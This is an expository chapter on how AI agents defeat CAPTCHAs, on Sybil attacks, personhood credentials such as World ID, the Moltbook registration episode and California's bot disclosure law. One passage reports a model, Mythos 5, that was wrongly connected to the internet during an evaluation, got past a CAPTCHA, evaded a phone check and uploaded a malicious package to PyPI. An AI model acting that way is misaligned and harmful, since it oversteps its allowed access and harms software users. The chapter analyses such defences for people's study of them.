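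Google's reCAPTCHA, the most widely used service, then made the puzzle a fallback. *Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026) describes its two current versions. Version 2 shows a box labelled "I'm not a robot". When a visitor clicks it, Google assesses their browser, cookies and browsing history, and shows an image puzzle only if these leave doubt that the visitor is human. Version 3 has no box. It scores the visitor's behaviour from 0.0 (highly suspicious) to 1.0 (very probably human), and the website sets the passing score. Visitors who score lower may still get an image puzzle.

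A score of this kind isn't a CAPTCHA by the 2003 definition, because it depends partly on outsiders not knowing how Google calculates it. It also estimates how closely a visitor resembles people Google has seen before, rather than testing whether the visitor can do a task, as the puzzle does.

### Measurements from 2023 and 2024

By 2023, published bots were beating people at most of the common puzzles. Searles and colleagues paid 1,400 people to solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs. In the main study, 1,000 participants each solved ten. Half knew the study was about CAPTCHAs, and the other half thought they were testing account-creation forms. The table compares their results with the fastest attacks in the research literature.

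| Test | Human time | Human accuracy | Bot time | Bot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 s | 71–85% | 1.4 s | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 s | 81% | 17.5 s | 85% |
| hCaptcha images | 18–32 s | 71–81% | 14.9 s | 98% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 s | 50–84% | under 1 s | 99.8% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 s | not available | 5.3 s | 96% |

The comparison is rough. The bot results come from separate papers, which may have tested other versions of the puzzles. Human accuracy on distorted text is the rate at which people shown the same image gave the same answer, and ignoring differences in capitalization raises the average from 65% to 85%. The checkbox figure appears to be the share of people Google let through without a puzzle. But a CAPTCHA works only if people do clearly better than software, and none of these results shows that. If a website set three reCAPTCHA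 image puzzles and required two correct answers, about 91% of people and about 94% of bots would get in.

In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer reported that software they built at ETH Zurich solved 100% of the reCAPTCHA v2 image tests it attempted, compared with 68% to 71% in earlier work. They found no significant difference between the number of puzzles that humans and bots had to solve before getting through, so the puzzles no longer separated the two. They also found evidence that the system relied heavily on cookies and browser history. They still thought the web needed a working test of some kind, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers demonstrate 100% success rate in bypassing online CAPTCHAs*.

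The tests also took people's time and tried their patience. In a follow-up study by Searles and colleagues, 174 of 574 participants gave up before the end, even though they were paid. The study asked for ten CAPTCHAs in a row, which few websites do, so a shop would probably lose a smaller share of its customers. In *Dazed & Confused* (2023), Searles, Prapty and Tsudik followed more than 3,600 users of a university's account service for 13 months and concluded that reCAPTCHA v2 should be retired.

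### How current agents fare

The software in those studies was built to solve CAPTCHAs. But a general-purpose agent encounters a CAPTCHA while doing another task, and has to notice it, understand it and click in the right places before it expires.

*COGNITION* (2025) found that the strongest closed models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed about 50% to 60% of tests on the first attempt. If a website allows retries, that is enough for most purposes. A visitor who passes half the time has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of passing at least once in three independent attempts.

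*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, June 2026) tested eight agents on ten kinds of puzzle. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% of the puzzles on a plain web page. For eight kinds, the benchmark could also check whether the agent's clicks and drags were consistent with actually working through the puzzle.

| Agent | Only the answer checked | Answer and actions checked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 23.8% |
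| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 51.0% | 11.3% |

These agents were much better at finding the answer than at producing the expected movements, which suggests that scoring behaviour still worked to some extent in mid-2026. However, Song and colleagues judged the movements by their own rules and did not reproduce any company's full bot detection. The AI companies have also released stronger models since.

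In September 2026, Sivakorn and Gottlieb reported that software using free AI models on an ordinary laptop passed 92.6% of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions. They used fresh browsers with no Google account or history so that Google would always show the image puzzle. In earlier tests, the models had solved 58% of one type of puzzle and 43.5% of the other, but a session can offer several puzzles, which gives the software more than one chance to pass. The researchers also found that a person with no technical skill could get through by giving an AI assistant instructions in plain language.

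The same month, a much more capable model struggled with CAPTCHAs. During a hacking evaluation, Anthropic told its Mythos 5 model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected it to the real internet. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) recounts that the model tried to register an account with PyPI, a public index of Python software, and got stuck on the CAPTCHA. A large part of the 1,022-page transcript of its reasoning concerned CAPTCHAs. In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, Schneier (2026) contrasted this with unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra had completed all 48 levels of a game made of CAPTCHAs, and wrote that "it's hard to know what to believe right now."

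The two kinds of result can be reconciled. Mythos 5 had to work out the whole procedure itself, and slow answers expired, whereas Sivakorn and Gottlieb had prepared their software in advance. Mythos 5 also eventually got past the test and uploaded a malicious software package, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report. The CAPTCHA delayed the model, which would have been useful if anyone had been monitoring it.

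### What replaced the puzzles

Most replacements for CAPTCHAs try not to ask the visitor to do anything. Researchers are exploring ideas such as behavioural biometrics, cryptographic proofs and blockchain-based identities, according to Communications of the ACM. Four methods are already common enough to compare.

**Device and network signals** describe where a request comes from and what sent it. Cloudflare, whose Turnstile service has offered an alternative to CAPTCHAs since 2022, looks at whether the request comes from a known agent, for example, and how often the same device has visited sign-up pages anywhere on Cloudflare's network (Reid Tatoris of Cloudflare, interviewed by IT Brew, 2025). The operator of a single website couldn't know how often a device has visited sign-up pages across that network, so the method favours companies that see a large part of the web.

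**Behaviour scores** use signals such as mouse movement. Tatoris thinks security should move towards blocking harmful behaviour rather than automation itself. A device that opens its hundredth account in a day is suspicious whether a person or an agent is using it. Checks for this kind of behaviour should keep working as agents get better at imitating people, although an agent may evade them by spreading its activity over many devices.

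A website can make the visitor's browser do a small calculation, often called **proof of work**. The website sends a random string *r*, and the browser tries one number *n* after another until the hash *H*(*r*, *n*) begins with *k* zeros in binary. This takes about 2ᵏ attempts on average, or about a million when *k* = 20, but the website can check the answer with a single hash. A person barely notices the delay from one calculation, while someone opening a million accounts has to do a million of them.

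In **device attestation**, a protected chip in a phone or computer uses a private key stored inside it to sign a statement that the device is genuine and running unmodified software. The website or an intermediary then verifies the statement. Apple and Google already offer checks like this to app developers. Attestation does not establish who is using the device, so an agent that operates a genuine phone passes. It limits mass abuse mainly because phones cost money, and only if someone limits how many accounts each phone can open.

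| Method | Privacy cost | Who may have trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Device and network signals | A large company can follow a device from site to site | People who share a network or hide their address |
| Behaviour scores | The company collects movements, cookies and sometimes browsing history | People who navigate by keyboard, voice or screen reader |
| Small computing costs | Very little | People with old or slow devices |
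| Device attestation | A fixed device key could link a person's visits | People with old, modified or unusual devices |

A blind signature can make attestation more private by letting an intermediary sign a token without seeing it. The intermediary checks the device and limits how many tokens it gets, but can't recognise a token when the device later uses it at a website. The device's maker still decides which devices count as genuine.

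Puzzles already worked poorly for many disabled people. Von Ahn and colleagues noted in 2003 that colour-blind people might fail a test that depended on colours. A blind person can't use an image grid and needs an audio version. Searles and colleagues cite measurements by Bursztein and colleagues in which audio tests took 28.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.8 seconds for distorted text. In the study by Searles and colleagues, older participants were also slower, by 0.09 seconds per year of age, or 3.6 seconds between a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old.

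Invisible checks spare these people the puzzle, but can fail them in a way that is harder to notice. Someone who uses a screen reader may never move a mouse, which could lower their behaviour score. The website may then show them an image puzzle anyway, or refuse them access, in which case they may never learn why.

### Ability, secrets and cost

A check on a remote visitor can require an ability that unwanted visitors lack, a secret they don't have, or resources they would have to spend. These three kinds of check fail for different reasons.

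| The check rests on | Examples | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Image puzzles, natural mouse movements | Software that learns the task |
| A secret | Signed requests, access tokens, the key in a phone's chip | Theft of the secret, or misuse by its holder |
| Cost | Computing puzzles, a phone number, the price of a device | An attacker who can easily afford it |

Tests such as CAPTCHAs, which identify humans by what they can do, stop working as AI improves. Making the task harder doesn't help for long, because ordinary people still have to be able to do it quickly.

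Checks based on a secret also depend on what computers can't do, because a signature is secure only while the mathematical problem behind it stays hard to solve. Von Ahn and colleagues expected computers to be able to factor 1,024-bit numbers one day, which would break some keys of that length. The usual remedy is a longer key, which makes forgery far harder but adds very little work for an honest user. A CAPTCHA can't be strengthened this way because its honest users have only their own eyes and hands, and no key to give them an advantage.

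This is a strong reason to expect signatures to outlast puzzles, but a signature doesn't show that a visitor is human, because software can sign with a key as easily as a person can. Once no quick task distinguishes people from agents, a website that needs to know whether a visitor is human has to rely on someone who has met or examined the visitor, which is the idea behind proof of personhood.

A website can require every visitor, human or not, to spend computing time or money, but this burdens some people more than others. Suppose a server processor is ten times as fast as an old phone and costs 5 cents an hour to rent. A puzzle that takes the phone one second takes the server a tenth of a second, so an attacker can solve a million of them for about $1.40. To make the attacker spend just one cent per account, the website would need a puzzle that took the server 12 minutes, and the owner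 of the old phone would wait two hours. Requiring money, such as a deposit, avoids the difference in hardware but still favours the rich. An agent that can spend its operator's budget or use stolen computing power may easily meet either requirement.

Real systems combine these foundations. A Google account with a long history improves a visitor's reCAPTCHA result, and such an account combines a secret (the password) with a history that takes years of ordinary use to build. In the PyPI episode, Mythos 5 faced both puzzles and a phone number requirement. It got past the puzzles but failed to obtain a phone number, which skill at puzzles couldn't supply. It then avoided the requirement by finding an email provider that didn't have one.

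### Whether a temporary defence was worth building

CAPTCHAs have failed, but that doesn't show they were a mistake. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes their premise as economic: the task took a human little effort but was expensive to automate, and the expense fell on anyone who tried to act at machine speed. CAPTCHAs never had to stop every bot. For years, attackers could pay people in "CAPTCHA farms" to solve the tests, but the wages for each fake account still made many schemes unprofitable.

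An attempt that costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p* costs *c*/*p* per success on average. Sivakorn and Gottlieb cite Halligan, a research system from 2025 that solved 60.7% of tests at 2.4 cents per attempt, or about 4 cents per success. At that rate, passing the tests for a million fake accounts would have cost about $40,000. The free models in their own study reduce this to the cost of running a laptop, so even the argument that image puzzles make abuse expensive is now weak.

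Von Ahn and colleagues also defended temporary tests on the grounds that a CAPTCHA has to work only at the moment someone answers it. An encrypted message, by contrast, may have to stay secret for decades, so it must withstand computers that don't exist yet. A program that reads distorted text in 2014 can't go back and open the email accounts that the test stopped programs from opening in 2004. When a puzzle stops working, the website can switch to another without losing the protection the old one provided.

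Replacement was also fairly easy. Websites that used reCAPTCHA left the choice of test to Google, which could change it without each site having to design a new one. In the terms used for agent infrastructure, the original test didn't transfer unchanged, but the arrangement around it could be extended. Old tests have remained in use, however. Sivakorn and Gottlieb cite a finding that more than a quarter of the top million websites use CAPTCHAs, 94% of them visual, and they call the image fallback the weakest link in the defence. Meanwhile, one early incentive for agent IDs, that websites could require them from visitors that fail a CAPTCHA, has largely disappeared.

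A temporary check on agents could be worth building for the same reasons, if it is cheap and the services that use it can replace it quickly. But the economic argument, like the volume threshold in the email rules, applies only to harms that depend on many successful attempts. If a test stops 90% of attempts, an agent that needs to get in only once has an 88% chance of succeeding within 20 independent tries.

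## Sybil attacks and proof of personhood

A website that can't test whether a visitor is human also can't easily tell how many different people its visitors are. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many separate participants to gain influence or escape sanctions. The name comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which dealt with networks of computers that rely on each other to store files or check results.

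Running many agents becomes a Sybil attack when the operator hides that they are all its own. A hotel chain could openly run 10,000 booking agents, each with an ID that names the chain, without committing one. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a Sybil attack in which a buyer on an auction site makes low offers under several names so that the seller thinks the item is worth less.

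### Why separate names don't prove separate parties

Douceur distinguishes entities, which are the real participants, from identities, which are the names and keys they use. Someone dealing with strangers over a network sees only the identities. Without a trusted authority, two strangers can show directly that they are separate only by doing something together that neither could do alone. In practice, each identity must demonstrate that it has some resource, such as computing power, storage or bandwidth.

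The test can't demand more than the weakest legitimate participant has. If that participant has resources *r*ₘᵢₙ and an attacker has *r*, the attacker can pass as up to

ρ = *r* / *r*ₘᵢₙ

separate participants (rounded down). The proof takes one line. If ρ minimal participants can pass the test, so can one party with their combined resources.

At best, a resource test limits how many identities an attacker can create. The limit disappears if the system tests identities at different times, because the attacker can reuse the same resources for each one. It also disappears if existing members can vouch for new ones and the attacker controls enough members to vouch for its own identities.

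Suppose 8,000 honest operators each run one agent on a marketplace where agents vote on which sellers to ban. To join, an agent must solve a computing puzzle that takes a cheap phone one minute. One operator wants 10,000 votes and rents servers with 2,000 times the phone's computing power.

| How the marketplace admits agents | The attacker's agents | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone solves a puzzle in the same minute | 2,000 | 20% |
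| Each agent solves a puzzle when it arrives | 10,000 after five minutes | 56% |
| As in the first row, but 20 members can vouch in a new one | 10,000 soon after the first 20 are in | 56% |

Only the first rule limits the attacker, who can get around it by renting five times as many servers. Douceur concluded that a system without an authority would need participants with nearly equal resources, would have to test all identities at the same time, and would need each newcomer to be vouched for by more participants than there are faulty ones. He considered these conditions unrealistic at large scale. Storage tests are a partial exception to the need for simultaneous testing, because the system can keep asking to see pieces of the data it told each identity to store. But such a test uses up most of an honest participant's disk for as long as it lasts.

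Some systems depend implicitly on an authority. A network that identifies computers by their addresses relies on the organisations that allocate those addresses. The Agent Name Service similarly relies on domain registrars, which will sell a customer as many names as the customer can pay for.

### Reputation when a new name is free

Bad ratings should deter misconduct even if nobody knows who is behind a name, though less so if anyone can drop a bad name and take a new one. Friedman and Resnick, in *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), found that cooperation can still survive in that case, but only because newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established participants.

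A simplified version shows why. Let *G* be the gain from cheating once, *c* the price of a new identity, and *d* the cost of being treated as a newcomer again. Cheating and coming back under a new name pays when

*G* > *c* + *d*.

If an agent can take $50 for goods it never delivers and then get a new identity for free, newcomers must face terms that are at least $50 worse to remove the incentive to cheat. Buyers might, for example, hold back payment or offer lower prices. Honest newcomers bear this cost too, since nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats.

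Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement can sustain significantly more cooperation than one in which newcomers must accept poor treatment from established players. Their model has many players who meet at random, have finite lives, can change their names, and occasionally make mistakes. Ways to avoid this limit change the price or the supply of names. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of seminar slides on their paper, van Deursen lists charging for identifiers and having players commit to an identifier.

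An agent instance can restart under a new key within seconds, so *c*, the cost of a new identity, is close to zero unless someone charges for it. The usual requirements for newcomers also work badly on agents. A waiting period barely hinders an operator, because it can register 10,000 names today and leave them until they are old enough. Requiring newcomers to complete some honest deals is little better if the operator's agents can deal with each other.

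Sybil attacks may already be happening on ERC-8004, a blockchain-based system in which AI agents register and collect feedback. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined feedback on three blockchains and flagged most of it as coming from Sybil identities. On one of them, Base, it flagged 92.6% of the feedback that came with a claimed proof of payment and the same share of the feedback with no evidence of any dealings. The proofs made no difference because the system didn't check them.

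The study recommends checking that a payment reached the rated agent's registered wallet before the feedback arrived. This would stop invented receipts, but an operator who owns both wallets could pay itself and lose only the transaction fee.

### Four ways to make identities scarce

Each of the main defences replaces a free name with something an attacker has trouble getting in quantity.

| Defence | What limits the attacker | Main assumption |
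|---|---|---|
| Central issuer | One credential per person | The issuer can recognise someone who applies twice |
| Deposit or fee | The price of each identity | Misuse earns less than the attacker expects to lose |
| Scarce resource | The attacker's share of computing power or storage | Nobody has far more than anyone else |
| Social graph | Ties of trust with honest people | Attackers can win only a few such ties |

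A central issuer is the only one of these defenses that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each entity gets only one identity, and that in practice someone has to check by hand or in person. The issuer must also find and cancel lost and stolen identities. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) adds that it is hard to find one issuer everyone in the world trusts, and that demands for payment or sensitive information may drive people away.

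A service can require a deposit without collecting any information about its owner. If the service keeps a deposit *D* whenever it detects misuse, and detects it with probability *p*, the expected loss is *pD*. A $5 deposit and a 50% detection rate would deter any misuse that earns less than $2.50 per identity. The operator with 10,000 agents would have to tie up $50,000, which is too much for posting fake restaurant reviews but perhaps not for manipulating a financial market.

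### Limits based on trust between people

SybilGuard is designed to work without an issuer or a payment. It uses a network that links people who know and trust each other, such as colleagues or relatives. An attacker can create any number of false identities and link them to each other, but can connect them to the rest of the network only by gaining a real person's trust. The links between honest people and false identities are called attack edges, and SybilGuard limits how many false identities are accepted for each one.

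1. Each participant makes a fixed table that pairs every incoming link with an outgoing one.
2. A newcomer and the participant checking them each trace routes through the network by following these tables. In a network of a million people, a route has about 2,000 steps.
3. The checker accepts the newcomer if enough of the checker's routes cross one of the newcomer's.

Honest people's routes usually meet, because a long route through a well-connected network passes through many parts of it. A false identity's route has to enter the honest part of the network through an attack edge. All routes that cross the same attack edge follow the same path from then on, because the tables are fixed, and differ only in how many steps they have left. With *g* attack edges and routes of *w* steps, an honest participant will therefore, with high probability, accept no more than

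*g* × *w*

false identities. Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, in *SybilLimit*, redesigned the protocol to reduce the number accepted through each edge. The first four rows below give their comparison. The last applies it to the operator with 10,000 agents.

| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in false identities per attack edge, for *n* honest participants | At most in proportion to √*n* log *n* | At most in proportion to log *n* |
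| False identities per attack edge, for a million honest participants | About 2,000 | About 10 |
| Attack edges at which the guarantee ends | About 15,000 | About 100,000 |
| Attack edges needed to outnumber the honest participants | 500 | Nearly 100,000 |
| Attack edges needed for 10,000 agents | 5 | 1,000 |

Defences of this type have little room for further improvement. Yu, Gibbons and colleagues proved that any such defence must accept at least a constant number of false identities per attack edge.

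Both protocols assume that honest people are connected well enough for a random route to reach any part of the network quickly. The SybilLimit paper tested this on data from three real networks, the largest with nearly a million members, and found that 10 to 20 steps were enough. AI gives no particular reason to doubt this assumption.

The assumption that attackers can form few ties with honest users is much more vulnerable. Researchers had already found that it failed in some online social networks, where people accept requests from strangers. SybilGuard requires stronger ties, and suggests that friends agree on a shared secret through another channel, such as a phone call. But software can now hold a phone call in a cloned voice, and a deepfake has already passed for a chief financial officer on video.

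To get 10,000 agents past SybilLimit, an operator needs 1,000 attack edges, which are trust ties to honest users. If one in every hundred people comes to trust the operator after an hour of conversation, forming those ties takes 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work for one person. Agents could hold the conversations at the same time and finish within days. SybilLimit would still bound the number of agents accepted per attack edge, but the number of edges would no longer be small.

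People could instead count only ties formed face to face, which an agent can't fake by itself. This would work better in a village than in a marketplace whose members never meet.

### Personhood credentials

Personhood credentials also depend on an offline step. Adler and colleagues define them as digital credentials that show the holder is a real person without revealing which person. The credentials rely on AI systems being unable to pass as a person in the physical world or defeat the best cryptography, as was the case in 2024.

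The proposal's two basic requirements are that an issuer gives each person at most one credential and that nobody can link the holder's activity at different services, even if the services and the issuer compare records. The issuer could be a government that offers a credential to everyone with a tax number, or a private organisation that uses biometrics. The Canadian province of British Columbia already issues a similar credential.

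In a common design for such systems, the holder's phone stores a secret key that never leaves it. For each service, the phone calculates

pseudonym = *H*(secret key, name of the service),

where *H* is a hash. It also produces a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that shows the pseudonym came from a validly issued credential without revealing which one. As with the pairwise identifiers proposed for agents, the pseudonym differs from one service to the next. At any one service it stays the same, so a second sign-up or a return after a ban is visible there.

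Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers to one, because a single issuer would have too much power. Each person can then use at most one credential from each issuer a service accepts. If a marketplace accepts three issuers and allows one account per credential, an operator who wants 10,000 accounts needs the credentials of at least 3,334 people.

People who hold personhood credentials may be willing to sell them. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" if a credential can open any number of accounts at a service. People would verify accounts and then hand them to software, much as workers at CAPTCHA farms solved puzzles for bots. If each service limits the number of accounts per credential, each seller can help only a few times. Regular re-authentication requires the original holder to prove they still have the credential, so a sold credential expires. Neither measure stops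 someone from lending a credential and turning up for each check.

Goods similar to personhood credentials are already bought and sold. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that puts illicit account registration at between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022, and criminals can buy photographs of people holding up their own passports. These examples involve ordinary accounts and identity checks, so they show that people will sell such things but not what a personhood credential would cost.

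Making lost credentials easy to replace reduces the incentive to steal them, since the thief won't have them for long, but it also makes it easier for one person to collect several. A strict issuer may lock out someone who has only lost their phone. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and a hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents.

The paper also proposes that people use their credentials to back AI agents. A marketplace could then check that a real person backs each agent, and suspend that person's right to back other agents if the agent causes harm. Backing would be voluntary, but agents without it might look suspicious, because people with nothing to hide would have a reason to back theirs.

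A personhood credential lets a marketplace exclude the person behind an agent but, unlike an agent ID that leads to a named operator, doesn't tell a victim whom to sue. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that some dealings will need a fuller system. Personhood credentials also don't fit companies, which run many of the agents. A company could use its registration instead, but one person can set up many companies.

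### World ID in 2026

World ID is the largest attempt to build such a system. Its main credential requires a visit to an Orb, a device that scans the eyes. Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company that led World ID's early development. The personhood credentials paper had three lead authors, two of whom worked at OpenAI. The paper thanks a Tools for Humanity employee for his contributions but says it doesn't endorse World ID or any other system.

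World cut staff in June 2026, according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* (2026). The following month, it raised $52 million in a sale of its own cryptocurrency led by the investment firm Pantera Capital. Dina (2026), in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale*, reports that the money will help expand World ID on Zoom, Tinder and Docusign.

In October, World released its identity app in more than 150 countries. The app manages three kinds of proof, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes that one of them, Proof of Human, still requires an Orb, so downloads overstate the number of people who have that proof. World also outlined possible checks for agents that act on a person's behalf. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes new tools for banks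 that combine a check for a live person, cryptographic credentials and agent verification.

Adler and colleagues cite World's own count of 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. Two rivals were much smaller. Proof of Humanity had about 17,000 members in 2022, and Idena had several thousand. But World's sign-ups still amounted to less than one person in a thousand worldwide, so a service that required World ID at that time would have turned away nearly everyone.

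By August 2024, some governments had restricted World's data collection on the grounds that it broke local laws, then lifted some of the restrictions. A national ban on this kind of system slows its growth and leaves honest people in that country without a credential, while an attacker can still look for people selling credentials in other countries.

World has its own cryptocurrency, and Adler and colleagues warn that a token can create complex financial relationships between an issuer and the people it enrols. Someone who signs up mainly for money may also be more willing to sell the credential later, although this is a guess about motives, not evidence of sales.

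### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, had no limit on registration. Within days, it reported 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz then found its database open to anyone. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents, and a simple program could have registered millions more.

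The figure of 88 is arithmetically correct but misleading about how people used the site. Gal Nagli, who worked on the investigation for Wiz, had registered a large share of the agents himself. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reports that Nagli had an agent register 1 million, while The Daily Wire's *Did AI Social Network Moltbook Need Humans After All* gives about 500,000. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) explains that linking an agent to a human was also optional, so some agents may have had no listed owner.

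*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted 184,909 agents that had posted or commented, about 12% of those registered. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found 55,932 over fourteen days. The table shows each count divided by Wiz's figure of 17,000 owners.

| Agents counted | Number | Per owner |
|---|---|---|
| All registered | 1.5 million | 88 |
| Without Nagli's, if he registered 500,000 | 1 million | 59 |
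| Without Nagli's, if he registered 1 million | 500,000 | 29 |
| Ever posted or commented | 184,909 | 11 |
| Posted or commented within fourteen days | 55,932 | 3 |

The last two rows are approximate because the site gained owners after Wiz counted them. Still, without inactive accounts, the number of agents per owner falls from 88 to between 3 and 11. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites the gap between agents and owners as evidence of fabricated identities. The gap is better evidence of how easy it was to create identities, since many owners may have run several agents openly, and one security researcher created at least a third of the total.

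Li found that four accounts, coordinated to within a second, wrote 32% of all comments. Their share fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened. A limit of one account per person would have stopped this only if one person owned all four accounts, since four people could have done the same thing within the rules. A limit on comments per account would have worked in either case.

People could also post as agents on Moltbook, which is the opposite of the problem most websites have. Among agents with enough posts to analyse, Li classified 54.8% as influenced by humans because their posts were irregularly timed. A personhood credential could have limited the number of agents per person, but it couldn't have shown that an agent wrote its own posts.

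### Limits on sponsors as agents improve

A limit tied to a person or a deposit doesn't depend on agents being weak. However capable an agent is, it has no iris for World's Orb to scan, and its operator has to pay the same deposit as everyone else. As long as the cryptography holds and the issuer is honest, these limits should work for more capable agents with little change, unlike limits that depend on people's trust being hard to win.

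Credential and deposit requirements apply to sponsors, the people or organisations that put up a credential or deposit for an agent. They don't limit what a sponsor's agents can do. An operator with 10,000 agents might get only one vote on a marketplace, yet could still use all of them to search other companies' software for flaws. A more capable agent may not need many identities anyway. If one agent can write a persuasive message to each of a million people, it gains little from a thousand false names.

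Deposits have to grow with the harm an agent can do. A $5 deposit is reasonable for an agent that might post spam, but it would not deter one that could steal $100,000. With a 50% chance of detection, deterring that theft would take a deposit of more than $200,000, which hardly any honest individual could afford. Services could set the deposit according to what the agent asks to do, but they would have to judge the possible harm in advance.

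Sponsors can also lose control of their agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes an experiment by Cui and Du in which an attacker controlled a minority of the agents in a debate. Their confident arguments drew the other agents towards the answer the attacker had chosen. If an attacker hijacks a thousand agents that belong to a thousand real people, a check for duplicate sponsors won't detect the attack, because each agent has its own genuine sponsor.

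More capable agents are also likely to be better at finding people willing to lend a credential and persuading them that lending it is harmless. Lenders risk losing access to services, which gives them some reason to refuse. But with unlinkable pseudonyms, a service can ban a lender without being able to identify them, and the ban doesn't apply to other services. Making lenders easier to trace would deter more of them, but it would weaken the privacy that personhood credentials were meant to protect.

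## California's bot disclosure law and the laws that followed

Personhood credentials would let people prove that they are human, but lawmakers have mostly started with bot disclosure laws, which require disclosure that an automated account or chatbot is not human. California passed the first such law in the United States in 2018, when the main worry was that bots would deceive shoppers and voters.

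### What the 2018 law prohibits

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), in force since 1 July 2019, defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". Running a bot is legal. Someone who uses one breaks the law only if all of these conditions hold:

- the bot deals online with a person in California;
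- the user intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity;
- the user's purpose is to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication;
- the user wants to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

The condition about content makes the law quite narrow. A bot that poses as a happy customer and invents a product's merits is illegal, but one that hides that it is a bot and describes the product accurately seems to be legal. Sampson and Van Eecke report in *California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act targets bot disclosures in elections and transactions* that lawyers have read the part about sales more broadly, generally taking it to include any customer service bot.

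Anyone using a bot can avoid liability under the law by disclosing that the account is a bot. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot deals with. It doesn't have to include the owner's name or a way to complain.

The law imposes no duties on platforms, web hosts or internet providers. It defines a platform as a site or app with at least 10 million monthly US visitors for most of the past year, but the ban covers bots on public sites of any size.

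The law fits AI agents badly. An assistant that shops through a user's own account is probably not a bot under the definition, since the user has done much of what happens in that account. Amazon would also have had trouble using this law against Perplexity, because the orders Perplexity's assistant placed were genuine, even if the assistant posed as an ordinary browser.

### Free speech, vague terms and enforcement

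The law is narrow largely because of free-speech objections. Its first version covered all bots, whatever their purpose. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2018), a digital civil liberties group, shared the concern about Russian bots in the 2016 election but argued that a general duty to label bots would restrict protected speech and fail under the First Amendment. People speak through software, and someone who programs an account to post a line of their poetry every day is still the author of those posts.

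The bill's first version would also have required platforms to take down suspected bots. EFF later wrote that this provision would have become a censorship tool, threatened anonymity and led platforms to remove lawful posts by humans. Anonymity is threatened because a person accused of being a bot may have to prove who they are to keep the account. The legislature dropped the provision, and EFF welcomed the result.

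This compromise removed the part of the bill that most resembled counterparty enforcement. Platforms can see the traffic and block accounts, which a state prosecutor cannot do. A law requiring websites to refuse unidentified agents would face the same objection if websites mistook people for agents.

Another problem was the law's definition of a bot, in which ABTL (2019), an association of business trial lawyers, found the phrases "substantially all" and "the result of a person" unclear. If an employee takes over a customer service chat after a few automated exchanges, the account may not count as a bot. The law also defines "person" to include companies, so a company could argue that its bot's posts are the result of a person, namely the company.

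The law doesn't specify an enforcer or a penalty. Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019) explains that private individuals can't sue under it, but California's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation under the state's Unfair Competition Law. Someone first has to find the violation, and the essay *A New Law Makes Bots Identify Themselves* objects that the state government isn't equipped to identify bots. No case under the law seems to have become well known, which could be because nearly everyone complies or because offenders are too hard to catch.

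In 2025, a bill, AB 410, would have removed the conditions about intent, sales and votes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) describes the committee's proposed version, which would have applied to any bot that a reasonable person could take for a human. The person using the bot would have had to ensure that it disclosed that it was a bot at first contact and answered truthfully when asked. State and local prosecutors could have sought civil penalties.

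The committee expected that bad actors would not disclose. It still saw a benefit, because people would learn from everyone else's disclosures how common bots are and become more careful. But disclosures could also make people less careful. Once they are used to bots being disclosed, they may take the lack of a disclosure as a sign that they are talking to a human.

The bill passed the Assembly but stalled in a Senate committee in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). The central provision of the 2018 law, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, still had its original wording in May 2026.

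### How later laws changed the design

Later laws dropped the need to prove that anyone meant to deceive. Utah's *S.B. 226* (Utah Legislature, 2025) requires a business that uses generative AI to deal with a consumer to say so if the consumer clearly asks. People in regulated occupations, such as medicine, must disclose it prominently even if no one asks when the use is high-risk, which roughly means personal advice on matters like health or money. The law also protects a business from enforcement if its AI discloses that it is AI at the start of each interaction and throughout, which gives a cautious business a reason to disclose more than it has to.

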